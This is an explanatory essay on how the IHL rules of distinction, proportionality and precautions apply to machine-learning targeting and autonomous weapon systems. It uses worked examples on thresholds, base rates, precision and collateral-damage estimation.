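# Predictability and reliability of machine-learning targeting systems under the rules of distinction and proportionality

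## The rules of attack and the systems used to find targets

Machine-learning targeting systems are computer programs that armed forces use to find, identify and rank possible targets and, in some weapons, to strike them. These programs learn to recognise a tank or a fighter from large numbers of examples rather than from rules written by engineers. Some run inside autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Others are decision-support systems, which propose, rank or describe targets for a human who decides.

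International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. It has no separate rules for machine-learning targeting systems, so the ordinary rules on attack apply. Those rules bind people, and "commander" here means anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack and so bears legal duties for it. Much of what the rules require depends on what the commander could expect before the attack began, so whether a commander can apply them depends partly on how well he or she can anticipate a learned system's behaviour.

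### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets out the rules of attack. Under the rule of distinction (Article 48, with Articles 51 and 52), a party may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. If there is doubt about a person, or a place such as a house or school, Articles 50 and 52 require the attacker to presume civilian status. The rule of proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

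A treaty binds only the states that join it. The Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* counts 175 ratifications as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Distinction, proportionality and precautions still bind these states under customary international law, which grows out of general practice that states accept as legally binding. The standard survey of that law is a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of IHL. The study's chapter *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) concludes that state practice establishes the rule in both international and non-international conflicts, and words it almost exactly as the Protocol does. The study lists distinction under Rules 1 and 7. A guide by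 the Swedish organisation Diakonia identifies the basic duty to take precautions as Rule 15.

### What a commander could know beforehand

The words "expected" and "anticipated" place the legal assessment before the attack. The best-known judicial statement of this is *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations court. The trial chamber convicted Galić, a former commander of the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo, over a campaign of shelling and sniping against the city's people. It held that an attack is disproportionate if a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available to the attacker, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The chamber treated distinction in a similar way. An attacker may not attack a person unless it is reasonable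 to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant.

The chamber noted that the proportionality rule does not refer to the damage an attack actually caused. It also cited Germany's declaration on ratifying the Protocol, which rejects judgment "on the basis of hindsight". An attack that kills many civilians may therefore have been lawful if no reasonable commander would have foreseen the deaths. An attack can also be unlawful even if the civilian harm it causes is not excessive. In one of the shelling incidents it considered, the chamber found that the attack, when planned, had clearly been expected to cause excessive civilian harm, although half of the victims were soldiers.

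The judgment concerned mortars and rifles, not software, but it matters for learned systems because its standard is objective. It asks what a reasonable person would have made of the available information, so a commander is not excused by leaving a test report unread. On any natural extension to software, that information would include trial results, the model's known weaknesses and its earlier errors in the same campaign. It is much less clear what the standard requires when no one involved knows how the system will behave in the place where it will be used.

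Second, Galić was on trial for crimes, and a conviction requires more than a breach of the rule. The prosecution had to prove that the attacker knew of the circumstances that made excessive casualties likely and that he acted wilfully, which the chamber read to include recklessness but not mere negligence. A commander who carelessly trusts a poor system may therefore fail in the duty of precautions without committing the crime for which the tribunal tried Galić.

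### From sensor to strike

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* uses a fictional case to show how the parts of a targeting system connect and the order in which the steps occur. Airwars monitors civilian harm in war and is critical of these systems. It describes the story as simplified, and a fictional case is not evidence of how often the steps go wrong.

The sequence starts with sensor data. An army watching a town in enemy territory from which its opponent has launched attacks collects satellite images, phone signals, intercepted messages and camera footage. In the next step, detection, software picks out anything that may deserve attention. Here an algorithm searches the satellite images for unusual changes and flags twelve sites in a month. At one of them, a disused community centre, unmarked trucks come and go. The army draws an electronic boundary around the building and receives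 an alert when a phone crosses it.

The software then assigns what it has detected to a category, a step called classification. The phone sends a text, and a machine translation of it contains the words "launching soon". Registration data link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Another program uses his calls, his social media contacts and his movements past street cameras to estimate, on a scale from one to ten, how likely he is to belong to the opposing army. Christo scores seven, which is the cut-off set by the army using the system, so the system labels him a member.

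Image-recognition software gives each object in a picture a score for every category it has learned, and developers often present the highest score as a confidence, such as 0.94 for "truck". Software can also use scores to rank hundreds of people or buildings so that analysts look at the highest-scoring ones first, though even the top entry may be a weak candidate.

In the Airwars story, a human analyst at the end of the chain has three minutes to review the evidence behind the score. The analyst cannot read the original messages, skips part of the file and confirms the label. A drone then films four people loading trucks. Its software labels the cargo as large boxes or crates and the people as military-aged males, and the analyst urgently recommends a strike. Each stage uses the output of the stages before it, so if the first text was mistranslated, the error remains unless somebody goes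 back to the original.

### Where a person decides and where a weapon fires

Christo's case involves a decision-support system. An autonomous weapon could use the same sensors and recognition model, and would differ only at the last step. With decision support, a person considers the particular target, at that place and time, before anyone fires, whereas the commander's last necessary act with an autonomous weapon is to activate it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* explains that sensor readings then trigger the use of force whenever they match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not choose the specific target, and probably will not know exactly when or where the strike will come.

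In the ICRC's view, the commander must assess, at the time of activation, the legality of every strike the weapon might carry out across the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes in the meantime. This requires much more foresight than approving one strike on one building. The commander must also consider several parts of the system together, because the ICRC lists the accuracy of the sensor, the software that triggers the strike and the accuracy of the strike itself among the factors that determine performance. If each of these three works 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three work together only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

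*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) compares two uses of an object-identification system whose workings the user cannot inspect. The system already poses a difficulty when it only identifies objects. In a weapon that engages what it identifies, it may cause mistaken engagements that nobody foresaw or perhaps could have foreseen. The human step in decision support protects against this only to the extent that the person has the time and some independent means to catch an error. A person with three minutes and a machine translation has little of either, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens the safeguard further.

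Autonomy is also distinct from machine learning. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 154 systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and 50 used automatic target recognition to support a human decision. The autonomous weapons of that period mostly ran on simple hand-written rules. An air-defence system, for example, fires when an incoming object is within a certain speed range and on a certain trajectory. Anyone with access to the code can read that condition, but a learned system has no explicit condition of this kind in its code.

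### Training, test data and the threshold

Developers of a learned recognition system usually begin with a large set of images that people have labelled, for example as tanks or buses. During training, the program predicts a label for each image, compares it with the label people gave, and adjusts its internal numbers, often many millions of them, so that later predictions are slightly closer. The resulting model relies on patterns that separated tanks from buses in those images rather than on a definition of a tank supplied by a person, and those patterns may or may not be the ones a person would use.

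Developers test a model by running it on labelled examples that they kept out of its training. Reports and sales material cite the share it gets right, but that figure strictly describes its performance on those examples. The ICRC points out that developers cannot train a model on every input it might meet, and can assess its performance only against the data they have. In most systems, training stops before use begins. Some models continue to learn in the field, so the model in use is no longer quite the one the developers tested.

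To turn scores into labels, someone must set a threshold, and the system reports a target when a score is at or above it. Choosing the threshold always involves a trade-off. Suppose a model examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers and 900 are civilian trucks. Launchers tend to score higher, but some camouflaged launchers score low and some trucks carrying pipes score high. Three different thresholds might give the following results, which are invented but plausible.

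| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | Civilian trucks labelled as launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 135 |

The direction of the change does not depend on the invented numbers. Lowering the threshold can only add vehicles to the list, so the number of missed launchers can only fall and the number of false positives (protected people or objects that the system labels as targets) can only rise. No threshold avoids both errors as long as the scores of launchers and trucks overlap. Only a better model or better sensor data can reduce both at once.

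The person who sets the threshold decides which kind of error to prefer. In the Airwars story, a cut-off of eight would have left Christo off the list, along with any real fighters who scored seven. That person may be an engineer or a staff officer far from the attack, and a commander who receives only a list of names cannot tell from it how the threshold was chosen. The confidence figure beside an entry does not establish how reliable the entry is, either. The ICRC gives the example of a self-driving car that identifies an object as "94% pedestrian", and asks what the number means for reliability and whether it ought to be 99.9%. The model produces this figure itself, and only a comparison with known cases can show whether objects with that score are pedestrians 94 times in 100. The match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right is called calibration.

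### Reliability and predictability

Debates about these systems centre on reliability and predictability, which people often confuse. The ICRC defines reliability as how consistently a system functions as intended, which is in effect a measure of how often it fails. Reliability can be expressed as a rate that holds for stated conditions. Predictability is knowledge of how the system will function in any given circumstances of use, including the resulting effects.

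The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a separate study of the second property, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020). Holland Michel describes a demand that AI do what its users expect, which he calls predictability, and do so for intelligible reasons, which he calls understandability. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a later summary of the institute's work, adds that neither quality is static or universally measurable, since both depend on the environment and on how well the people involved can understand the system. A manufacturer therefore cannot give a system a single predictability figure that holds for all users and environments. For example, a reconnaissance drone may be quite predictable to a crew that has flown it over the same valley for a month, and much less so to the crew that takes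 over from them.

The ICRC also distinguishes between two senses of predictability. A system is predictable in the narrow sense if its user knows how it works, and in the broad sense if the user knows what will result from using it. An anti-personnel landmine is predictable in the narrow sense because everyone understands its mechanism, and it may also be reliable, detonating every time something heavy enough presses on it. But the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it or when. The ICRC gives a more modern example, a loitering munition that circles over an area and dives at a particular type of radar signal. Its user may know exactly how it works without knowing which radar it will hit or whether there are civilians beside it.

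The broad sense of predictability is closer to what the Galić test requires, because the expected casualties of an attack are effects, not mechanisms. People can have the broad kind of knowledge with little of the narrow kind. Airline pilots can foresee what an autopilot will do without having read its code, because they have long experience with it in recurring conditions. When conditions change, that experience is no longer a reliable guide, and users have to reason mainly from their understanding of the process. Machine learning removes much of that understanding because, as the ICRC observes, neither developers nor users of many learned models can say why a given input produced a given output. The states that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva disagree about how much of either kind of knowledge the law requires.

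A system can also be reliable but unpredictable, or predictable but unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary of terms for autonomous systems, separates the two because a system can fail predictably. A recognition system that labels objects correctly 99% of the time is reliable but unpredictable if its errors follow no known pattern. About ten of every 1,000 labels will be wrong. The errors may be scattered at random, or they may all involve one type of vehicle that serves as an ambulance in the next town, and the commander cannot tell which. The commander therefore knows of no place, time or type of object to exclude that would reliably bring the error rate below 1%.

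A system might work perfectly in clear air and fail every time there is fog. If fog covers the area on 30 days out of 100 and the system runs once a day, it succeeds only 70% of the time, which is poor reliability. But a commander who knows about the problem can switch the system off on those 30 days and use it on the other 70 without error. This makes it easier to use lawfully than a more reliable system whose failures the commander can't anticipate. Real systems rarely fail so neatly, and someone has to find out that fog causes the failures before a commander can avoid them.

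The commander with the first system can foresee something, since an error rate is a kind of foresight. Spazian and colleagues describe the resulting paradox as one of "known unknowns". It may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical failure that they could not specifically have anticipated. Yet everyone knows that all autonomous systems sometimes fail, and that knowledge may be a basis for anticipating harm even when nobody can tell when or how it will occur. The judges in Galić did not have to decide whether an error rate is enough to make harm "expected" when it gives no indication of where the errors will fall.

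## Distinction and the meaning of an error rate

An error rate describes how a system performs over many cases, but the rule of distinction applies to each attack separately. A commander who orders a strike on a vehicle needs grounds for believing that this vehicle is a military objective. A test score can supply part of those grounds, but only together with facts that no test contains, mainly how common real targets are in the area of the attack.

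### A specific target, verified as far as feasible

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, attackers must verify, as far as feasible, that each target is a military objective and is not specially protected, as hospitals are. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* points out that there is no general list of required measures.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information about a possible target, assesses how reliable that information is, decides whether the target meets the legal definition of a military objective, and confirms that the object about to be hit is the one the information describes. The last task can fail even when the others succeed. During the Kosovo war, for example, NATO aircraft struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken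 it for a different building.

Verification concerns the particular object, not its class. Enemy rocket launchers are military objectives, but that does not establish that the shape on a sensor is a launcher rather than a lorry. Sari finds support for this reading in the case law. In *Strugar*, which concerned the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the Yugoslavia tribunal looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević*, its appeals chamber refused to accept that attacks were lawful merely because of the character of the zones where they took place.

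The duty is one of conduct, not result, so an attacker who does everything feasible and still hits a civilian has not breached it. States generally define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, interprets this as a comparison between the civilians a measure would spare and its military disadvantages, such as slower operations or missed targets. An army should therefore first measure how often its system is wrong, because otherwise it cannot tell what any further safeguard would achieve. Suppose a slower version of the software would halve the errors. If 20% of flagged targets are wrong, the slower version spares 20 people or objects in every 200 flagged. If only 1% are wrong, it spares one in every 200, which may not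 justify the delay. The law could therefore require the slower version for the first system but not for the second.

Autonomous weapons complicate the timing of verification. Sari objects to the ICRC's demand for a complete legal assessment at activation, because nobody can verify a specific object before the weapon has found one. On this view, the weapon itself has to carry out part of the verification after activation. The Protocol does not reserve that task to humans, but it does require human involvement where, other things being equal, people could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine. Whether or not this view is correct, the commander at activation mostly knows only a rate for the individual target, which is how often things that match the profile are what they seem to be.

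### Attacks that strike without distinction

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which are attacks of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. It covers three situations. In the first, the attacker does not aim at a specific military objective, for example when firing an accurate gun at random into a town. In the second, the attacker uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific objective, such as a crude long-range rocket fired at one building in a city. In the third, the weapon's effects cannot be limited as the law requires, as with a disease agent that spreads from person to person.

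Customary law also bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC explains that this ban concerns the normal or expected circumstances of a weapon's use, while the rule on indiscriminate attacks concerns the circumstances of one attack. A weapon that reliably identifies tanks in empty desert may comply with the weapons ban, but a commander may still violate Article 51(4) by activating it beside a busy road. The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon set to engage a type of troop carrier. The attack is indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, or does not know what else might trigger one.

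Article 51(4) does not mention a permissible error rate. Wolf suggests, without giving a figure, that using a method with an "extremely high" rate of false positives may amount to an indiscriminate attack if human operators do not correct them. Whether wrongly flagging as few as 2% of civilian vehicles is extreme depends on how many civilian vehicles there are.

### One test score in two places

Suppose that in trials a system detects 95% of rocket launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. An army uses it in a district with 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers and the rest are civilian. On average, the system flags 9.5 of the launchers and 19.8 of the 990 civilian vehicles. Only about a third of the roughly 29 vehicles it flags are launchers.

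The army then uses the same system at a remote site with 20 vehicles, 10 of them launchers. The system again flags 9.5 launchers on average, but it flags only 0.2 civilian vehicles (2% of 10), so about 98% of the flagged vehicles are launchers. The table adds an intermediate case.

| Vehicles | Launchers among them | Launchers flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are launchers |
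|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 20 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 98% |

The last column is the system's precision, the share of the things it labels as targets that really are targets. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the system examines. If *d* is the share of launchers detected, *f* the share of other vehicles wrongly flagged and *b* the base rate, then

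precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

With this system, launchers must make up about 2% of all vehicles before a flag is more likely to be right than wrong, and about 16% before 90% of flags are right. To reach 90% in the district of 1,000 vehicles, the developers would have to cut the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags from 2% to about 0.1%.

The phrase "false positive rate" can hide this difference. Wolf uses "rate of false positives" in one passage for the share of non-targets that a method flags, and in another for the share of flagged items that are not targets. In the district, the first figure is 2% and the second is 68%. A commander deciding whether to strike a flagged vehicle needs the second figure, but a manufacturer's test report can give only the first unless the test had the same proportion of targets to civilians as the district.

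In the district, an autonomous weapon that strikes everything it flags would hit about two civilian vehicles for every launcher, and a commander who knew this could hardly describe the strikes as directed at launchers. At the remote site, the commander would have good grounds for treating each flagged vehicle as a launcher. The same test score therefore supports lawful use at the site but not in the district. Even at the site, there is about an 18% chance that the weapon would strike at least one of the ten civilian vehicles, which is a problem for anyone who accepts the ICRC's demand that users ensure the legality of "any and all possible strikes".

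A high base rate is not enough by itself, either. The flag matters because it is evidence about an individual vehicle. A commander who shelled all 20 vehicles at the site because half of them are launchers would instead be relying on the character of the zone, as the defence did in *Dragomir Milošević*.

With a decision-support system, the list of 29 may still be useful even if it is too weak to justify a strike. It reduces 1,000 vehicles to a number that drones or analysts can examine one by one, and it can be a lawful reason for that closer examination. If analysts with independent evidence rejected three-quarters of the false positives and none of the launchers, precision would rise from 32% to about 66%. Automation bias and lack of time can make the real gain much smaller.

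The commander has to estimate the base rate from other intelligence, and it changes during a campaign. If the enemy moves nine of the ten launchers out of the district, precision there falls to about 5%, even though the software is the same. Successful strikes also lower precision. Once the army has destroyed nine launchers at the remote site, one launcher and ten civilian vehicles remain, and precision on a new scan falls from 98% to about 83%. These figures assume that the 95% and 2% rates hold outside the trials, but error rates often rise in unfamiliar surroundings.

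### Why recognising a shape does not settle status

A rocket launcher is a favourable case because its appearance is good evidence of its legal status. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars qualify by nature. A hill may qualify by location, a hotel by use while troops are staying there, and a bridge by purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it.

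A hotel that housed troops looks the same after they leave. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it is used that way. The next day it may be carrying a family. Purpose is even harder to judge, because it depends on what the enemy intends. The ICRC therefore recommends a treaty rule limiting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. It warns that a weapon seeking utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

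The status of people depends even more on conduct and context. Soldiers may be attacked because they belong to the armed forces, but not once they surrender or are left defenceless by wounds or sickness. Civilians may be attacked only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can look much like one about to raise it. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, mention a person digging a hole beside a road, who may be planting a bomb, and a person walking towards an insurgent camp with a weapon, who may be carrying it only to protect against bandits. In both cases, a camera could record every movement correctly without showing the person's purpose.

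Lawyers sometimes disagree about whom the software should identify. Schmitt and Schauss hold that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, apart from medical and religious personnel. The ICRC's guidance on direct participation limits this to members with a continuous combat function. A program that identified the group's members without error would still list people, such as cooks, whom the guidance treats as civilians.

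Wolf distinguishes the features that make something a lawful target from "proxy" features that merely tend to accompany them. A uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets for belonging to the enemy's forces, not for what they wear. It is an excellent proxy in a conventional war between disciplined armies. Where fighters wear no uniform, software can combine many weak signs that someone belongs to an armed group, as the Israeli system Lavender reportedly did with people in Gaza. In Wolf's illustration, someone who shows all ten signs has a 90% probability of belonging to the group, and someone who shows nine has a probability of perhaps 75 or 80%.

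Proxies also matter for objects. Sari contrasts the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on hostile radar emissions, with a hypothetical weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition. The Harpy confirms its target by the emission that defines the category. The other weapon searches an area for things that resemble learned images of, say, self-propelled artillery, so its reliability depends on how closely the learned features track the legal category. For example, if people labelled the trucks in the test images as "military" by their shape, a score of 98% measures recognition of the shape, and the 2% error rate does not include trucks of that shape that were carrying refugees.

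### How much doubt is too much

The presumption of civilian status in Articles 50(1) and 52(3) protects people and objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes. It does not expressly cover an ambiguous vehicle, but Schmitt and Schauss consider it self-evident that doubt can rule out attacks on other objects too. They also argue that an attack can be lawful despite some doubt, because states have always fought with incomplete information.

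States and lawyers disagree about how much doubt an attacker may have about a target. According to a 1987 Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, even slight doubt obliges the attacker to seek more information, but many lawyers reject this standard as unrealistic. Sari collects the positions in national manuals. The British manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, which excludes mere speculation. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it added that the presumption does not override commanders' duty to protect their troops.

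Norway's standard is the only one that translates directly into a number. A flag in the district of 1,000 vehicles has a 32% chance of being right and fails that standard, while flags in the other two areas pass. It is not clear whether 84% amounts to reasonable certainty. A figure of 98% would probably satisfy every standard except that of the 1987 commentary.

Many specialists oppose a fixed threshold of certainty. Schmitt and Schauss argue that it neither reflects how armed forces select targets nor balances military need against humanity. They think the required certainty depends on the situation. A commander might act on weaker evidence against a launcher that seems about to fire on a city than against a parked supply truck that a drone can watch for another hour. Schmitt and Schauss express how these factors relate in formulae but warn against using them to calculate decisions. Sari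 similarly concludes that the required certainty varies with the military advantage and the risk posed by misidentification. This flexibility makes the standard harder to enforce. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a study of how AI is changing these rules, notes that the "reasonable commander" test already leaves a significant margin of appreciation.

Software, however, needs a numerical threshold for doubt. Sari argues that a system gives effect to the presumption of civilian status if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a level that a reasonable commander would accept in the circumstances. Damian Copeland, a legal scholar whom Sari cites, disagrees, arguing that words such as "doubt" in the treaty text refer to distinctly human thought. The ICRC likewise denies that a formula can capture a person's status.

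Because base rates differ, the same cut-off on a model's score leaves different amounts of doubt in different places. At the cut-off used in the trials, a flag leaves a 2% doubt at the remote site and a 68% doubt in the district. A numerical threshold therefore makes sense only if it applies to the probability that a flag is right in the place of use, and even then it works better as a minimum requirement than as permission to fire. A commander with other reasons for doubt, such as a report of refugees on the road, would still have to act on that doubt.

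### When a machine's error is an honest and reasonable mistake

An attacker can take every feasible precaution and still strike civilians in the sincere belief that they are fighters. Lawyers call this an honest and reasonable mistake of fact. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) illustrates the problem with an automated gun that guards a military base. The gun identifies people as threats if they carry weapons within a set perimeter and show signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings. One night, villagers carrying machetes for self-defence flee an attack by an armed group. They approach the base across the fields and do not heed the warnings. In one version, sentries confirm the threat and the commander authorises fire, while in the other, the gun fires without confirmation.

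It is unclear whether either attack violates the rule of distinction. Some scholars read the rule as purely objective, so that an attack on civilians breaches it whatever the attacker believed. They point out that the Protocol mentions a state of mind only in its list of grave breaches, which covers wilful attacks on civilians. Others hold that an honest and reasonable mistake is no breach, and cite states' practice of compensating victims without admitting legal responsibility. Pacholska observes that states also do this after obvious violations, so the payments are weak evidence for either position. Pacholska also considers the uncertainty an old gap in the law rather than a product of AI. The test in the *Galić* judgment, which turns on what the attacker could reasonably believe, fits the second position better, although the case concerned an individual's criminal guilt and not a state's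 responsibility.

Even if reasonable mistakes excuse an attack, the commander must show that relying on the machine was reasonable. Voss (2025), in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, argues that a reasonable targeting decision depends on a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods behind an assessment, its uncertainties and the alternative explanations. A commander who knows only that the screen reads "launcher" has evaluated none of these. In the story of the villagers, the reasonableness of the decision depends largely on whether anyone considered that civilians near a front line might run towards a base at night, carry tools and fail to understand a loudspeaker.

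Calling the error a malfunction would not help much. Pacholska notes that a mechanical malfunction usually counts as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control that excuses it from responsibility, while an overlooked design failure may make the state responsible for an inadequate weapons review. A false positive is rarely a mechanical malfunction. When a model labels a water tanker a "launcher", it has applied its learned patterns to an object that resembles a launcher, and nothing has broken.

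### Whether a known error rate makes the deaths foreseen

Some would go further and say that such errors are no longer mistakes once the army has measured them. A commander who orders 1,000 strikes on targets from a list with 98% precision can expect about 20 of them to hit the wrong people or objects, and cannot claim to be surprised when they do, even without knowing in advance which 20 it will be. *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, a commentary on a strike on a school in Iran, argues that the more frequent algorithmic errors become, the harder it will be to call them reasonable. It adds that deliberately using a system with known flaws could imply a form of indirect intent to target civilians.

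The usual reply is that every weapon has a known error rate. Bombs miss, fuses fail and tired soldiers misread what they see. If knowing statistically that errors will occur made an attack unlawful, no army could lawfully fight. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why targeting with AI support should produce more false positives than targeting by humans alone.

The reply makes one sound point, that a commander can have good grounds for each strike and still know that a long series will include errors. Similarly, a person can reasonably believe each of 100 well-supported statements while knowing that one or two are probably false. Foreseeing errors in a series of strikes does not mean intending them, and it does not remove the grounds for any single strike.

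Recognition errors differ from a bomb's inaccuracy in two important ways. When a bomb misses a launcher and hits a house, the attacker was aiming at a military objective, and the law requires weighing the expected harm to the house against the value of destroying the launcher. If software mistakes a bus for a launcher, however, the bus is the target, and destroying it brings no military advantage to weigh against the deaths. A bomb's typical miss distance also varies little between districts, whereas the recognition system's precision fell from 98% to 32% between two places without any change in the system. Its record in one place is therefore a poor guide to its precision in the other unless the commander also knows the base rates.

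Scale and repetition weaken the reply further. A 2% error rate that is tolerable in one urgent strike means about 20 wrong strikes in a campaign of 1,000, and the benefit of a better check grows with the number of strikes. On Wolf's account of feasibility, a large campaign may therefore require safeguards that a single attack does not. Errors also form patterns. *“Mistakes” in War*, an analysis of the American military's own assessments of civilian casualties, finds that errors in the US counterterrorism campaign were far more common than most people acknowledged, and attributes them to a system that predictably produced them because it did too little to learn from them. An army that knows its software confuses water tankers with launchers cannot treat the next destroyed tanker as an honest and reasonable mistake unless it has acted to address the problem.

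Criminal liability is narrower. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* notes that international criminal law does not currently punish negligence in such cases, and *Galić* set the minimum at recklessness. A commander at the remote site who strikes a civilian vehicle after careful checks is far from reckless. But a commander in the district who knows the figures and strikes all 29 flagged vehicles has made no mistake of fact, because he or she had no grounds to believe that any particular vehicle was a launcher.

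## Proportionality and the forecast of civilian harm

A commander who has good grounds for treating a vehicle as a rocket launcher must still apply the rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b). This means predicting the "expected" civilian harm and the "anticipated" military advantage, then deciding whether the harm would be "excessive". Software can plausibly improve both predictions. Deciding whether the harm is excessive is a value judgement, and specialists disagree about whether software should play any part in it.

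### Two forecasts and a value judgement

According to *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Chatham House, 2018), an attacker must count the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would not occur without the attack and that a reasonable person in the attacker's place should have foreseen. The harm need not be immediate. If bombing a power station stops a water-treatment plant and people later die of disease, those deaths count as long as each step was foreseeable. The American manual excludes "remote" harms because they are hard to predict accurately, a position that Schmitt and Schauss reject.

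An attacker can foresee a harm without thinking it probable. On Chatham House's reading, harm can be "expected" without any particular degree of certainty, and its likelihood affects only how much weight it receives. Cluster munitions, for example, scatter small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and may kill a passer-by months later. Any attacker can foresee such deaths, and their weight depends on the share of duds and on how close people live. The error rate of a recognition system resembles a dud rate, since it is a known frequency of failures that nobody can predict individually. If the comparison holds, an error rate can make harm "expected" even when it does not show where the errors will fall, a question that *Galić* left open.

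The anticipated advantage is also a forecast. It must be military rather than political, and it carries less weight the less likely it is. Schmitt and Schauss break its likelihood into the chance that the target is what the attacker thinks it is, the chance that the strike destroys it, and the degree to which its destruction would have the desired effect on the enemy. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an insurgent leader is in a house, an 80% chance that the bomb would kill him there, and a 50% chance that his death would disrupt the group. The attacker has a 36% chance of gaining the advantage (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (Chapa, 2022) gives an example of a wrong forecast. In 1998, American cruise missiles hit their intended site at Khost in Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda's leaders were expected to be meeting, but Osama bin Laden was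 in Kandahar.

Deciding whether civilian harm would be excessive takes a value judgment as well as a forecast. Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether a radar station is worth three lives, because lives and military advantage have no common unit. Chatham House cites two easy cases from military manuals: bombing an isolated fuel tanker in a densely populated city would be excessive, and striking an ammunition depot beside a farmer ploughing a field would not. Most disputes fall between these. After a NATO airstrike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen in Afghanistan, Germany's federal prosecutor concluded in 2010 that even several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths would not have been disproportionate. Another prosecutor could have accepted the same facts and reached the opposite conclusion.

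Lawyers disagree about how far the expected civilian harm must outweigh the military advantage for an attack to be disproportionate, and better data about a target would not resolve this. Schmitt and Schauss think the harm must significantly outweigh the advantage, and the Harvard Manual, an expert restatement of the law on air and missile warfare, sets the same threshold. Chatham House finds no such requirement in the rule.

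### How armed forces estimate collateral damage

Armed forces call incidental civilian harm "collateral damage", and several have formal methods for estimating it before a strike. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter by Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a common five-level method that can estimate the number of civilian casualties. Its inputs include the weapon, the distance of people and buildings from the blast, the strength of the structures and the population density.

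A simplified example with invented figures shows how the inputs combine. A bomb will destroy a building with 500 square metres of floor space. The standard occupancy figures for such a building are four people per 100 square metres at night and one by day, and planners expect half the occupants to die. The estimate is 10 deaths among 20 occupants at night and 2.5 among 5 by day, so striking by day instead of at night reduces the expected deaths by three-quarters. But if displaced families have moved in and tripled the number of occupants, a night strike will kill about 30 people while the estimate remains 10.

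The estimate also determines who may approve the strike. American forces used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to refer the decision to a superior. The value was reportedly 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero in some later operations. The Pentagon had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018.

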